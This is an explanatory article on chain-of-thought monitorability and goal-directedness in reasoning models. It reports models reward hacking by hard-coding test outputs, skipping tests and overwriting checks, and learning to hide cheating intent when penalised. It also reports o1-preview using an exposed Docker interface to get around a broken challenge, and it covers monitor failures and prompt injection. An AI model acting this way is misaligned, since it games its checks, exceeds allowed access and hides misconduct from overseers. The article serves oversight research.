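# Do inference-time search and reasoning reinforcement learning make language models easier to monitor or more goal-directed?

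## Reasoning models and the two effects in dispute

A reasoning model is a large language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out its working at length before it answers a question or takes an action. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early example, in September 2024. Two years later, reasoning models operate computers, write software and carry out research projects. Researchers disagree about whether the training makes these models easier or harder to supervise. Because the working is text, an overseer who reads it may learn of a plan before the model acts on it. But the training also rewards results however the model gets them, which could produce a model that pursues results harder, cheats to get them and hides the cheating. Both effects could occur in the same model.

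### How a language model writes

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or other symbols. It computes a probability for every token that could follow the text so far, draws one, adds it to the end and repeats. A chain of thought is text the model produces this way for its own use before it answers. Because each new token becomes part of the input, an early step can change everything after it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe the chain of thought as a working memory. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, each computation runs through a stack of layers in one direction. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only through a written token, so sufficiently hard tasks push the model to write out its reasoning.

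In a thought experiment that appears in TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale*, researchers at Bar-Ilan University in Israel imagine a person who works on a problem at a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds. The person may leave one word on the board before each loss. After many rounds, the words on the board have led to the solution, but none of them records the ten seconds of thinking behind it. Similarly, a model depends on its chain of thought, even though the chain is only a partial record of the computation.

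Language models could already write out their working when a user asked, before reasoning models existed. Korbak and colleagues say the difference is in how training treats that text. Training pushes an ordinary chat model's working to look helpful and harmless, as it does everything else the model writes. With a reasoning model, the developer rewards the final answer and leaves the working largely ungraded. The working can therefore contain things that would lower the model's reward if they appeared in the answer, including an intention to misbehave.

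### From o1-preview to the agents of 2026

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), dates the company's first convincing results with reasoning models to mid-2023. The public first saw these models on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) and released an early version, o1-preview. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, the older GPT-4o solved about 9% of problems in a single attempt, o1-preview 45% and the full o1 74%. Accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and also rose when the trained model spent longer thinking.

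OpenAI hid the raw chain of thought from users and showed them a summary. In 2024 the company cited user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to keep the text useful for monitoring. It argued that monitoring would work only if the model could express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI could not train the chain of thought to comply with policy and did not want to show users the untrained text. Pachocki now ranks protecting the text first and preventing copying by competitors second.

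*DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025 by the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI, describes two models. For R1-Zero, the company took a base model, skipped the usual stage of imitating human-written solutions, and applied reinforcement learning with one reward for a correct final answer and another for placing the reasoning between the required tags. Single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, the model's responses grew longer and it began doing things nobody had shown it, such as rechecking earlier steps. It also mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. For R1, DeepSeek-AI added examples of conversational reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language, and accepted a slight loss of performance in return. That loss is a small example of a monitorability tax, the cost or lost capability that a developer accepts to keep reasoning readable.

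The models of 2024 and early 2025 mostly reasoned and then answered. An agent of 2026 reasons, calls a tool, reads the result, reasons again, and may exchange messages with people or other AI systems. Pachocki points out that developers have to supervise many of those messages and actions, which blurs the boundary between the reasoning they leave alone and the behaviour they grade. The tasks have changed too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, can find unknown security flaws and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access. OpenAI now automatically monitors all tool-using work in Astra's external deployment for misaligned behaviour.

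### One step of outcome-based reinforcement learning

Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a model for its final result, such as a correct answer or a passed test, and does not grade the steps that led there. A widely used version is Group Relative Policy Optimization, which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and used again for R1. The model makes a group of attempts at the same question (16 in R1's case), a program scores each one, and the algorithm turns each score into an advantage, a number that expresses how much better or worse the attempt did than its group:

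A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a coding task. The reward is 1 if the code passes the tests and 0 if it fails. In seven attempts, the model tries to write the function properly and fails. In the eighth, it writes in its chain of thought that the tests cover only three inputs, so a function that returns the three expected values will pass. It submits that function, which passes. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the reward or test instead of doing the intended task.

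The group mean is 1/8, or 0.125. The formula in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) takes the standard deviation over the whole group, which here is the square root of 0.125 × 0.875, about 0.331. The exploiting attempt gets (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about +2.65. Each failure gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about −0.38.

The algorithm then assigns that one number to every token in the attempt. An update raises the probability of all the tokens in the eighth attempt, including the hard-coded function, the sentence announcing the exploit, and any idle remark in between. It lowers the probability of the tokens in the seven honest failures, each by a smaller amount. Two other terms in the objective limit how far the model moves, one by capping the credit for large changes in a token's probability and the other by penalising distance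 from a reference copy of the model.

A success counts for more when it is rare. When nearly all attempts fail, or nearly all succeed, the standard deviation of the rewards shrinks, so the rare success or failure gets a large positive or negative advantage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this bias.

| Attempts that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
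|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

An exploit that turns up once, on a task the model cannot yet do honestly, therefore gets the largest push this group can give.

The reward doesn't depend on the announcement, so the attempt would have earned the same +2.65 if the model had exploited the tests without announcing it. A single training step reinforces whatever accompanied the pass, including the model's openness, and the dispute is about the cumulative effect of thousands of such steps. Process supervision instead grades the reasoning itself. *DeepSeekMath* tests a version in which a second model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that point on. If that second model gave low scores to announcements of cheating, the penalty would apply to the announcement itself.

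### More computation when the model runs

Training is one place to spend computation. Inference-time compute is computation spent when somebody runs the finished model, and it takes four main forms.

- Longer reasoning means that the model writes more before answering, often under an effort setting such as the low, high and max levels at which the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers the open-weight model GLM-5.3-Flash.
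- Parallel attempts mean that the model answers the same question many times and a vote or a score picks the winner, which raised o1's AIME result from 74% to 83% with a vote among 64 attempts and to 93% when OpenAI re-ranked 1,000 with a learned scoring function.
- Tree search applies the scoring earlier, to partial attempts, and extends only the promising branches.
- Recurrent depth passes the model's internal state through some or all of its layers repeatedly before each written token, so that the computation grows and the text does not.

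Inference-time search covers both parallel attempts and tree search. It does not change the model's weights, but selecting attempts by score can favour those that exploit flaws in the scoring, much as training can.

Recurrent depth has drawn most of the recent attention. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, give the example of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small open model that runs its 48 layers four times per token, for an effective depth of 192. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI uses a looped design in Astra, but the claim is not established, and Wang and colleagues treat it as speculation.

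### Monitorability, faithfulness and legibility

These words often stand in for one another, and the evidence gets muddled when they do.

Monitorability is how well an overseer can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as cheating, from what the overseer can see. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) includes actions and internal activations in what the overseer might see, but the term usually covers only the chain of thought. The overseer is normally another language model, called the monitor. In the evaluations used in *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), the monitor reads the chain of thought without the final answer and must predict a property of the model's behaviour. Some of these tests add an influence, such as a hint, to half the runs and check whether its effect is visible in the reasoning. Others check whether the monitor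 can predict a property of the final response, or whether the chain of thought contains the steps the task requires.

A common score for monitors multiplies the share of actual misbehavior that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it does not flag. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and wrongly flags 20% of honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero even though it catches all the cheating, because it also flags all the honest work.

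Faithfulness is how closely a chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can yet read the internal computation well enough to compare it with the chain of thought. Legibility is how easily a human or another model can understand the chain of thought. Emmons and colleagues grade it from 0 to 4, and a chain of thought that a person can follow can score a 4 even if it is confused, wrong or uninformative about the answer.

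Each of the three can come away from the others:

- Text can be legible and unfaithful. In April 2025 Anthropic's researchers slipped hints into test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). The rest read perfectly well and left out a cause of the answer. The figures probably overstate the problem, since Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava have shown that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them.
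- Text can be illegible and complete. R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese would confuse a reader with only one of the languages. Under the scheme of Emmons and colleagues, reasoning in the wrong language can score zero for legibility and still get full marks for coverage, meaning that every step the answer needed is there once somebody translates it. A bilingual monitor would lose nothing.
- Text can be monitorable without being a full account. A model that writes "Let's hack", a phrase that Korbak and colleagues quote from real transcripts, may leave most of its computation unrecorded. The monitor needs only those two words.

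Monitorability also depends on the monitor, and in one case a monitor did worse when it had more reasoning to read. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of GPT-6 Astra's actions and missed 19% of those containing a violation. When it also saw the full chain of thought, it missed 51%. Exame notes that OpenAI's technical documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain the gap, so the size of the gap deserves little weight.

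Some authors include the other two ideas in their definition of monitorability. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) defines a monitorable chain of thought as one that reflects the model's internal decision-making faithfully and legibly. But the paper's main measurement is the product score above, which tests prediction, so its results concern the narrower notion.

### Goal-directedness as behaviour

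Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system uses its available abilities to reach an outcome, works around obstacles and persists over time. This definition concerns only behaviour, so a system such as a chess program can be goal-directed whether or not it wants anything.

Suppose an agent is asked to repair some software but lacks permission to edit one of the files. A weakly goal-directed agent stops or drifts into tidying something else. A strongly goal-directed agent looks for another way to do the repair, uses whatever abilities it has, and returns to the task after an interruption. Whether this is welcome depends on how it gets around the obstacle, since it could ask the owner for access or break into the owner's account.

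Goal-directedness is separate from capability, since a model may have an ability and not use it for the task. It is also separate from misalignment. Pachocki uses "goal alignment" for the question of whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal set before it, and customers want a model to pursue that goal strongly. One case of reward hacking doesn't establish goal-directedness, because the exploit in the coding example could be a lucky find. Better evidence would be a model that looks for such exploits across unrelated tasks and tries another when someone closes the first. Measures of goal-directedness are meant to capture patterns of that sort.

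### Where the four positions stand

Monitorability and goal-directedness are separate quantities, and a model can gain on both or on neither, so a single measurement can't settle the dispute. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, shows that a model can improve on one related measure while getting worse on another. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for the more severe kinds of misaligned behaviour. Yet OpenAI also found it less monitorable, as it was less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it writes there. Fewer flags could mean better behaviour or, where the flagging relies on the reasoning, less visible behaviour, and telling which requires measuring behaviour and monitorability separately.

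The table shows how reasoning training and inference-time compute might change a model, and where the model would end up according to three of the four positions.

| | Goal-directedness changes little | Goal-directedness rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitorability rises** | Written reasoning makes models easier to oversee | Harder pursuit of goals, in readable text |
| **Monitorability stays flat or falls** | Both effects are smaller than claimed | Rewarding outcomes makes models pursue goals harder |

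People who hold that written reasoning makes models easier to oversee must expect a result in the upper row. The upper left is their simplest expectation, but the upper right is also consistent with their view, since an overseer can still read the plans of a model that plans more, provided it plans in text.

People who think that rewarding outcomes makes models pursue goals harder are committed to the right-hand column. They expect the lower right, because a model that gets better at reaching its goals may also learn to avoid whatever gets in the way, and an overseer reading its plans can be one of those things. They too could accept the upper right, where both claims in the dispute are true, if models turned out to pursue their goals openly.

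Sceptics of both claims expect results in the lower left. They think the training changes each quantity only modestly, or that much of the apparent change has other causes, such as greater capability or the design of the tests.

The remaining position does not fit a single cell, because its holders think the outcome depends on what the training rewards. Two models with equal amounts of reinforcement learning could therefore end up in different cells. Xiong and colleagues, for instance, found that early gains in monitorability varied with the mix of training tasks. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output.

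## The case that written reasoning makes models easier to oversee

The best-known case for this view is a 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations. They claim only that a monitor reading the chain of thought will catch some misbehaviour that would otherwise go unseen. It will also miss some, as every known method of oversight does. When the monitor flags something, the developer can block the response, replace it with a safer action or look more closely.

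The argument that written reasoning makes models easier to oversee differs for hard and easy tasks. For sufficiently hard tasks, the argument from necessity is that a model must write down its reasoning to finish. For easier tasks, the argument from propensity is that a model tends to write down its reasoning even when it doesn't have to. The necessity argument is more secure but applies to fewer tasks.

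### Long reasoning has to pass through text

A model might be asked to start with 7 and apply this rule ten times: halve the number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd. Each round needs the result of the previous one, so the model can't compute them in parallel. If it can complete only three rounds in the computation for a single token, it gets from 7 to 22, 11 and 34 before it runs out of layers. If it has to answer then, it can only guess, unless it has memorised the answer. If it can write down 34, it can continue from there to 17, 52 and 26. It then writes 26, works out 13, 40 and 20, writes 20, and reaches 10 in the final round.

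The model writes down only 34, 26, 20 and 10, and keeps the other six results internal. An overseer can still follow what the model was doing, and the model could not have reached 10 without writing down some of its steps. According to *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, users of the web forum 4chan discovered that a model could use its output as scratch paper. Researchers named the technique "scratchpad" in 2021 and "chain of thought" in 2022.

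Researchers can use arithmetic to partly check the claim that hard tasks force a Transformer to use its chain of thought as working memory, because the claim depends on the architecture.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate the opaque serial depth of Google's Gemma 3 models. This is the length of the longest chain of elementary operations, each on one or two numbers, that must happen one after another between one readable token and the next. The exact value is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same thing. Nobody can find that circuit in general, so they calculate upper bounds, which range from 4,490 for the model with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its upper bound is only 2.6 times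 as high.

A rule of thumb from Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, shows why. They work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and use a slightly different definition. For a standard Transformer they give

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside it), S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because most of the work consists of long sums, and adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds.

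A model with 60 layers and a width of 8,192, processing a text of 131,072 tokens, has a depth of about 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the width raises that to 5,400, and doubling the length of the text raises it to 5,220. Doubling the layers doubles the depth, but developers have added layers slowly. If the model could carry its internal state from one step to the next without writing, its depth would reach 5.16 million after 1,000 steps.

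Sheffield and colleagues report that no open-source reasoning model has a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if a closed model had more than twice that. They also cite a statement by Pachocki that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They point out that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it. So the architectural premise appears to hold in late 2026, though the only public evidence for Astra is the company's own statement.

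Sheffield and colleagues designed their depth measure to stay the same even if reinforcement learning garbles the chain of thought, so it does not show whether people can read the text. Korbak and colleagues base their case for readability on what they call a natural language prior. A model first learns to predict human writing, so it tends to use words with their human meanings. They grant that a model could come to use tokens with private meanings that nobody can decode. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this becomes more likely as other training incentives grow, although they judged that reasoning training had so far shaped the chain of thought less than the original training on text had.

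### Models write down plans they could keep to themselves

Some of the transcripts that Korbak and colleagues cite contain admissions that the model hardly seems to have needed for its task. One model wrote that it was transferring money because of instructions on a website. These instructions were a prompt injection, which is malicious text planted in material that a model reads to make it follow commands. A bank transfer takes little reasoning, so the model probably wrote the admission out of habit.

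In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (OpenAI, March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues suggest why models write down their plans to misbehave. Once a model has written that a task looks hard and that it might skip some of the tests, it becomes more likely to skip them than to make an honest attempt. Writing the plan down therefore helps the model carry it out, and training that rewards the result can reinforce both the written plan and the behavior.

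The habit also seems hard to suppress. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) reported that models told to keep information out of their reasoning often fail to do so. The reasoning is therefore useful for more than catching misconduct in progress. Korbak and colleagues note that a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals often reveals this in its reasoning, even if it never acts on its own goals. The reasoning can also show that a safety test is broken, or that the model has recognised it as a test.

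But a model's habit of reasoning openly can change. Korbak and colleagues warn that a model might learn that somebody reads its reasoning, or that a penalty on long reasoning might teach it to leave out important steps. They also don't know how much of the openness seen so far comes from necessity and how much from propensity. If most of it comes from propensity, past success in monitoring is weaker evidence about future models than it seems.

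### Ungraded reasoning has no direct reason to hide anything

Pachocki gives a reason to expect models to keep reasoning openly after training. If a developer rewards outcomes and neither rewards nor penalizes the reasoning, training doesn't directly reward hiding misaligned ideas from the chain of thought, as in the coding example in the previous section.

The model also has no direct incentive to reveal anything, so the argument works only if the model starts out open. That openness has to come from the natural language prior and the habit of writing plans down. Pachocki also acknowledges that a model need not write out bad tendencies that don't depend on its chain of thought, so an overseer can hope to monitor only the extra capability that comes from the reasoning.

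Korbak and colleagues point out that training a model to give answers that look good may also change its reasoning indirectly, because the same weights often produce both. The argument that written reasoning makes models easier to oversee no longer holds once a developer grades the reasoning itself. Baker and colleagues found that heavily penalizing a model for writing that it intended to cheat taught it to hide that intention.

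Another of their training runs had no such penalty and went as Pachocki would expect. They told a less capable model not to edit the tests for its coding tasks but left it able to do so, and they rewarded it when the tests passed. This reward made the model cheat steadily more, but it also made the model more forthright about what it was doing. As a result, GPT-4o, reading only the chain of thought, caught a growing share of the cheating and came close to catching all of it by the end of training.

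### What monitors caught in 2025

Baker and colleagues ran their main experiment while OpenAI was training its most capable reasoning model at the time, a relative of o1 and o3-mini. The model had to add features to programs so that all the tests passed. GPT-4o, a weaker model, monitored it for attempts to get past the tests without doing the work. The researchers compared a monitor that saw the whole record, including the reasoning, with one that saw only the tool calls and final output.

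During training, the model discovered two cheats that worked in nearly every environment. It could exit before all the tests had run, or raise an error that skipped them. Reinforcement learning quickly made both cheats common. A simple text search could find each use afterwards, so the researchers could count how many each monitor had caught.

| What GPT-4o saw | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both cheats together | Precision |
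|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and output only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Reasoning, actions and output | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The monitor that could read the reasoning missed 5 of every 100 such cheats, and the other missed 40. Precision, the share of flags that matched one of the two cheats, understates both monitors' accuracy because a flag on any other genuine cheat counts as a mistake. Korbak and colleagues argue that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful when the developer can easily have the model try again.

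The monitor that could read the reasoning also found cheats that worked only on particular tasks. On one task, the model noted that the tests checked a single function and that a real solution would be hard, and decided to "fudge" the function by making it always return true. On others, the model decompiled leftover files that contained the reference solution, or wrote its own version of an entire software library to overwrite the library's checks.

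This is good evidence that reading the reasoning helped GPT-4o catch these cheats. It is weaker evidence that reading the reasoning was the only way to catch them, since a text search could find the two main ones once people knew what to look for. A stronger model monitoring only the actions might have caught many of the cheats that GPT-4o caught only with the reasoning. No one knows how many cheats both monitors missed. OpenAI's researchers had come across few by hand, but they had not looked systematically.

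People who hold this view care that a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, because humans may eventually have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. OpenAI said chain-of-thought monitoring may be one of the few tools humans will have for this.

A Google DeepMind team led by Scott Emmons tested the necessity argument more directly in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). The team used tasks that models could do well only with a chain of thought, and checked whether they could still do them well while evading a monitor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that the models struggled, and *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) describes monitorability in these tests as perfect or nearly perfect. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that training a model specifically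 to evade the monitor would eventually work.

Korbak cites such results in reply to critics who point to tests in which models use hints without mentioning them in their reasoning. He says the model often doesn't need written reasoning on those tests, so the text may not reflect how it reached its answer. He points to work by Google DeepMind and the AI evaluation organisation METR that suggests written reasoning is more faithful on harder tasks.

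The OpenAI and Google DeepMind results come from 2025 models, and the models of late 2026 can do considerably more without writing out any reasoning.

### Harms that need little reasoning

An agent that already has the password to a company's database can delete it with one command, so a monitor has no long plan to read. Korbak and colleagues accept this objection and expect it to matter more as people trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks. They also warn that when a model can do a task without writing out its reasoning, innocent-looking reasoning is not strong evidence of safety.

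They reply that many of the most serious harms probably need long reasoning, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection. Examples are sabotage and self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of its developer's control. They call it an open question whether this holds for the worst harms generally. For simpler harmful acts, they rely on models' propensity to reason in writing and on other safeguards.

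How much this reply covers depends on how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Researchers measure this with a time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with 50% success. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 3.5 minutes on maths problems answered with no chain of thought, though Opus 4.5 itself estimated how long people would take. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used a wider set of questions and found that the horizon without written reasoning was doubling about once a year. The horizon with written reasoning, measured on software tasks, had been doubling twice as fast. Most of the gains since GPT-4 had therefore come from written reasoning, which a monitor can read.

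Astra has weakened that reply. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes, and the UK AI Security Institute estimates 30 minutes on maths. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers behind the paper had predicted that the horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The paper's estimate is rough because Astra solves nearly everything in the test set, but even the low end of its full range, 8 minutes, is above the 7 minutes predicted for 2028. A model could do a good deal of harm with tasks that take a human half an hour, though an operation that would take a skilled attacker several days should still need written reasoning.

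### The innocent notebook

A model that has to write down the steps of a task can still leave out its purpose. The model in the number puzzle had to write 34 in some form, but it never had to write why it wanted the answer. Similarly, bank robbers with poor memories might have to write down the guards' shifts, the layout of the building and the driving time to the motorway, but they wouldn't have to mention a robbery, and a police officer who found their notebook might take them for a delivery firm. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a chain of thought could contain only harmless-looking reasoning while the incriminating reasoning stays inside the model.

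Bürger and colleagues found that something similar happens even when nobody is trying to hide anything. They gave open models of up to 31 billion parameters tasks such as diagnosing thyroid disease from 22 facts about a patient. To make sure the reasoning was necessary, they kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it. They then removed one fact from the prompt and measured how much less often the model was right. If it was right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without, the fact must have influenced at least (50 − 40) / 50, or 20%, of the correct answers. A monitorable chain of thought should use the fact at least that often.

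For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%, but the chain of thought almost never used either fact as a reason. Most of the influence worked through the reasoning without appearing in it, rather than entering only at the end. To test this, the researchers kept reasoning that the model had produced without the fact and inserted the fact at the point where the model had settled on an answer. That produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for thyroxine.

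This undercuts Korbak's suggestion that omissions are mainly a problem on tasks where the model doesn't need to reason. It is weaker evidence about plans to deceive an overseer. A patient's sex can slightly influence many steps without any step being devoted to it, whereas a plan to deceive has to be worked out. Bürger and colleagues suspect that this difference is what matters. They predict that reasoning will become monitorable once the thing being monitored takes up enough consecutive steps, as they think it very likely did in the Google DeepMind tasks. They have not tested the prediction on dangerous behaviour. It also depends on conditions, including that nobody has trained the reasoning to look harmless and that the model has little control over what it writes.

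People who hold this view can reply that a model's written reasoning will look harmless only if the model can plan the harmful part without writing it down. To sabotage a project under supervision, a model would have to reason at length about the sabotage itself, working out what its overseers check and what they would overlook, and adjusting as the work went on. This reply is plausible for elaborate schemes, but it gets weaker as models become able to do more of that reasoning without writing it down.

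### What the case asks of developers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, made the same case in January 2026 in *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability*. It presents monitoring as one of several layers of defence and recommends norms to protect the conditions the case depends on. To keep written reasoning necessary, it says developers should prefer architectures that cannot reason at length without text, at least until other methods offer similar insight into a model. It also says they should not train the chain of thought to look nice, because that would give models an incentive to hide things. For the same reason, the Forum does not recommend publishing raw reasoning, which would create pressure to clean it up. It also wants developers to publish monitorability evaluations and to consider turning down a small capability gain if it would make the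 reasoning much harder to read.

These norms hold only "all else equal", and the Forum accepts that grading the reasoning might one day improve safety enough to justify the loss. Sheffield and colleagues add that developers should report their models' depth, which a company can calculate before training begins. Although OpenAI has tried to leave the reasoning ungraded since o1-preview, Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was diminishing, partly because its models had become much smarter even without written reasoning.

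## The case that rewarding outcomes makes models pursue goals harder

People who expect written reasoning to help oversight focus mostly on whether an overseer can catch misbehaviour. Other researchers think the training that lengthens the reasoning also makes models misbehave more. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues this in *Foom & Doom 2*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a broader version of the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement, which includes *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*. Their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also published an introduction to the subject, *The Problem* (2025).

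The argument has four premises:

1. Outcome-based reinforcement learning credits any means that scores.
2. Long, hard tasks reward persistence and finding ways round obstacles.
3. A model that acquires those dispositions in training also shows them in situations outside it.
4. A system that pursues outcomes strongly has instrumental reasons to resist interference, and an overseer who reads its reasoning can interfere.

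Byrnes concentrates on which behavior training rewards, while Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI say more about persistence and resistance. All of them worry mainly about systems that don't exist yet. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes says he is mainly concerned about "brain-like" AI, which would learn by reinforcement, and that he thinks today's language models are generally not scheming. MIRI writes about superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. But it also treats reasoning models as an early sign of what it fears, so its argument is also relevant to current systems.

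### The capture-the-flag episode

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the argument with an episode from OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024). In a capture-the-flag challenge, a player has to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. OpenAI gave one of these challenges to a version of o1-preview that lacked the released model's safety training. The model had to find a flaw in software running in a container, a partitioned environment inside a machine. A bug in OpenAI's test setup kept the container from starting, so the model had nothing to break into.

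When the model failed to connect, it scanned the network for a fault and found a control interface that OpenAI had left reachable by mistake. The interface controlled Docker, the program that ran the containers. The model used it to list the containers, identify the broken one and briefly try to work out why it had not started. When that failed, it launched a new copy of the container with a start command that printed the flag, and read the flag from the logs.

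OpenAI called the behaviour benign and within the range of ordinary system administration, but also wrote that the episode reflects "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". When the assigned goal proved impossible, the model acquired more resources and used them to reach it in an unexpected way.

Yudkowsky and Soares stress that OpenAI had trained o1 to solve general puzzles, not to hack, and conclude that "driven" behaviour comes automatically. A single episode can't support so general a conclusion, and this one can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of greater general capability. OpenAI did find that o1-preview and o1-mini were better than GPT-4o at revising failed plans, and that their reasoning skills contributed to more reward hacking. But it also found that they sometimes stuck with their first strategy when it didn't work.

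### Credit for whatever scored

With a pure outcome reward, an update raises the probability of everything the model did in a successful attempt, including any cheating. Byrnes describes this as selecting for success "by any means necessary". To show the effect he expects, he sorts a model's behaviour into lasting niceness, niceness that would turn to treachery given the chance, and grumpy or incoherent behaviour. A model that has learned from human text shows far more lasting niceness than the treacherous kind, because people who behave nicely in text usually keep doing so.

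In a sketch that Byrnes acknowledges is oversimplified, the shares start at 60% lasting niceness, 5% concealed treachery and 35% incoherence. Training on human ratings removes the incoherence. Raters can't tell lasting niceness from concealed treachery, so both grow in proportion, to about 92% and 8%. Byrnes thinks chatbots were roughly at this point before reasoning training. Rewarding correct results then reinforces whatever succeeds, and he expects treachery to gain at the expense of everything else. He bases this partly on theory and partly on reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more.

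Byrnes grants that early training environments had bugs and that developers will presumably fix them. But he argues that the training makes models more competent while worsening their ratio of treachery to niceness. Better tests would reduce this harm, but he doubts they can eliminate it, because a model can also score well by behaving as its trainers like for reasons of its own.

In OpenAI's tests on professional-level hacking challenges, most of the solutions that o1-preview and o1-mini found were shortcuts the contest organisers had not foreseen. One challenge was meant to require an advanced Python technique, but a simple one solved it. These shortcuts were legitimate, yet they suggest that a designer who wants to reward only the intended method will often fail.

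Developers can grade conduct as well as results. Pachocki describes training in which a grader, usually another AI, checks a model's actions against a written specification. He calls this very effective in the average case but brittle, since it depends on which situations the training covers. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, they followed a rule against social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). But they took other actions that were out of scope and went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other settings. So where developers grade conduct well, the premise applies only to means that the graders miss.

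### Long tasks and persistence

MIRI regards solving long-horizon problems as essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plan whenever the opponent interferes and keeps playing to win. People who say ChatGPT doesn't seem goal-oriented also tend to say it is bad at large projects, and MIRI thinks the two observations have the same cause.

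Training that rewards outcomes plausibly favours persistence, and does so much more strongly on long projects than on short tasks. On a project with 20 obstacles, a model that gets past each one 90% of the time finishes about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), while a more persistent model that gets past each one 99% of the time finishes about 82% of the time. The more persistent model therefore earns the reward nearly seven times as often, compared with only 1.1 times as often on a task with one obstacle.

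In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares borrows an example from Yudkowsky to explain what he means when he says that an AI "wants" something. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to talk about its goals. Soares uses "wants" to mean only this kind of behaviour.

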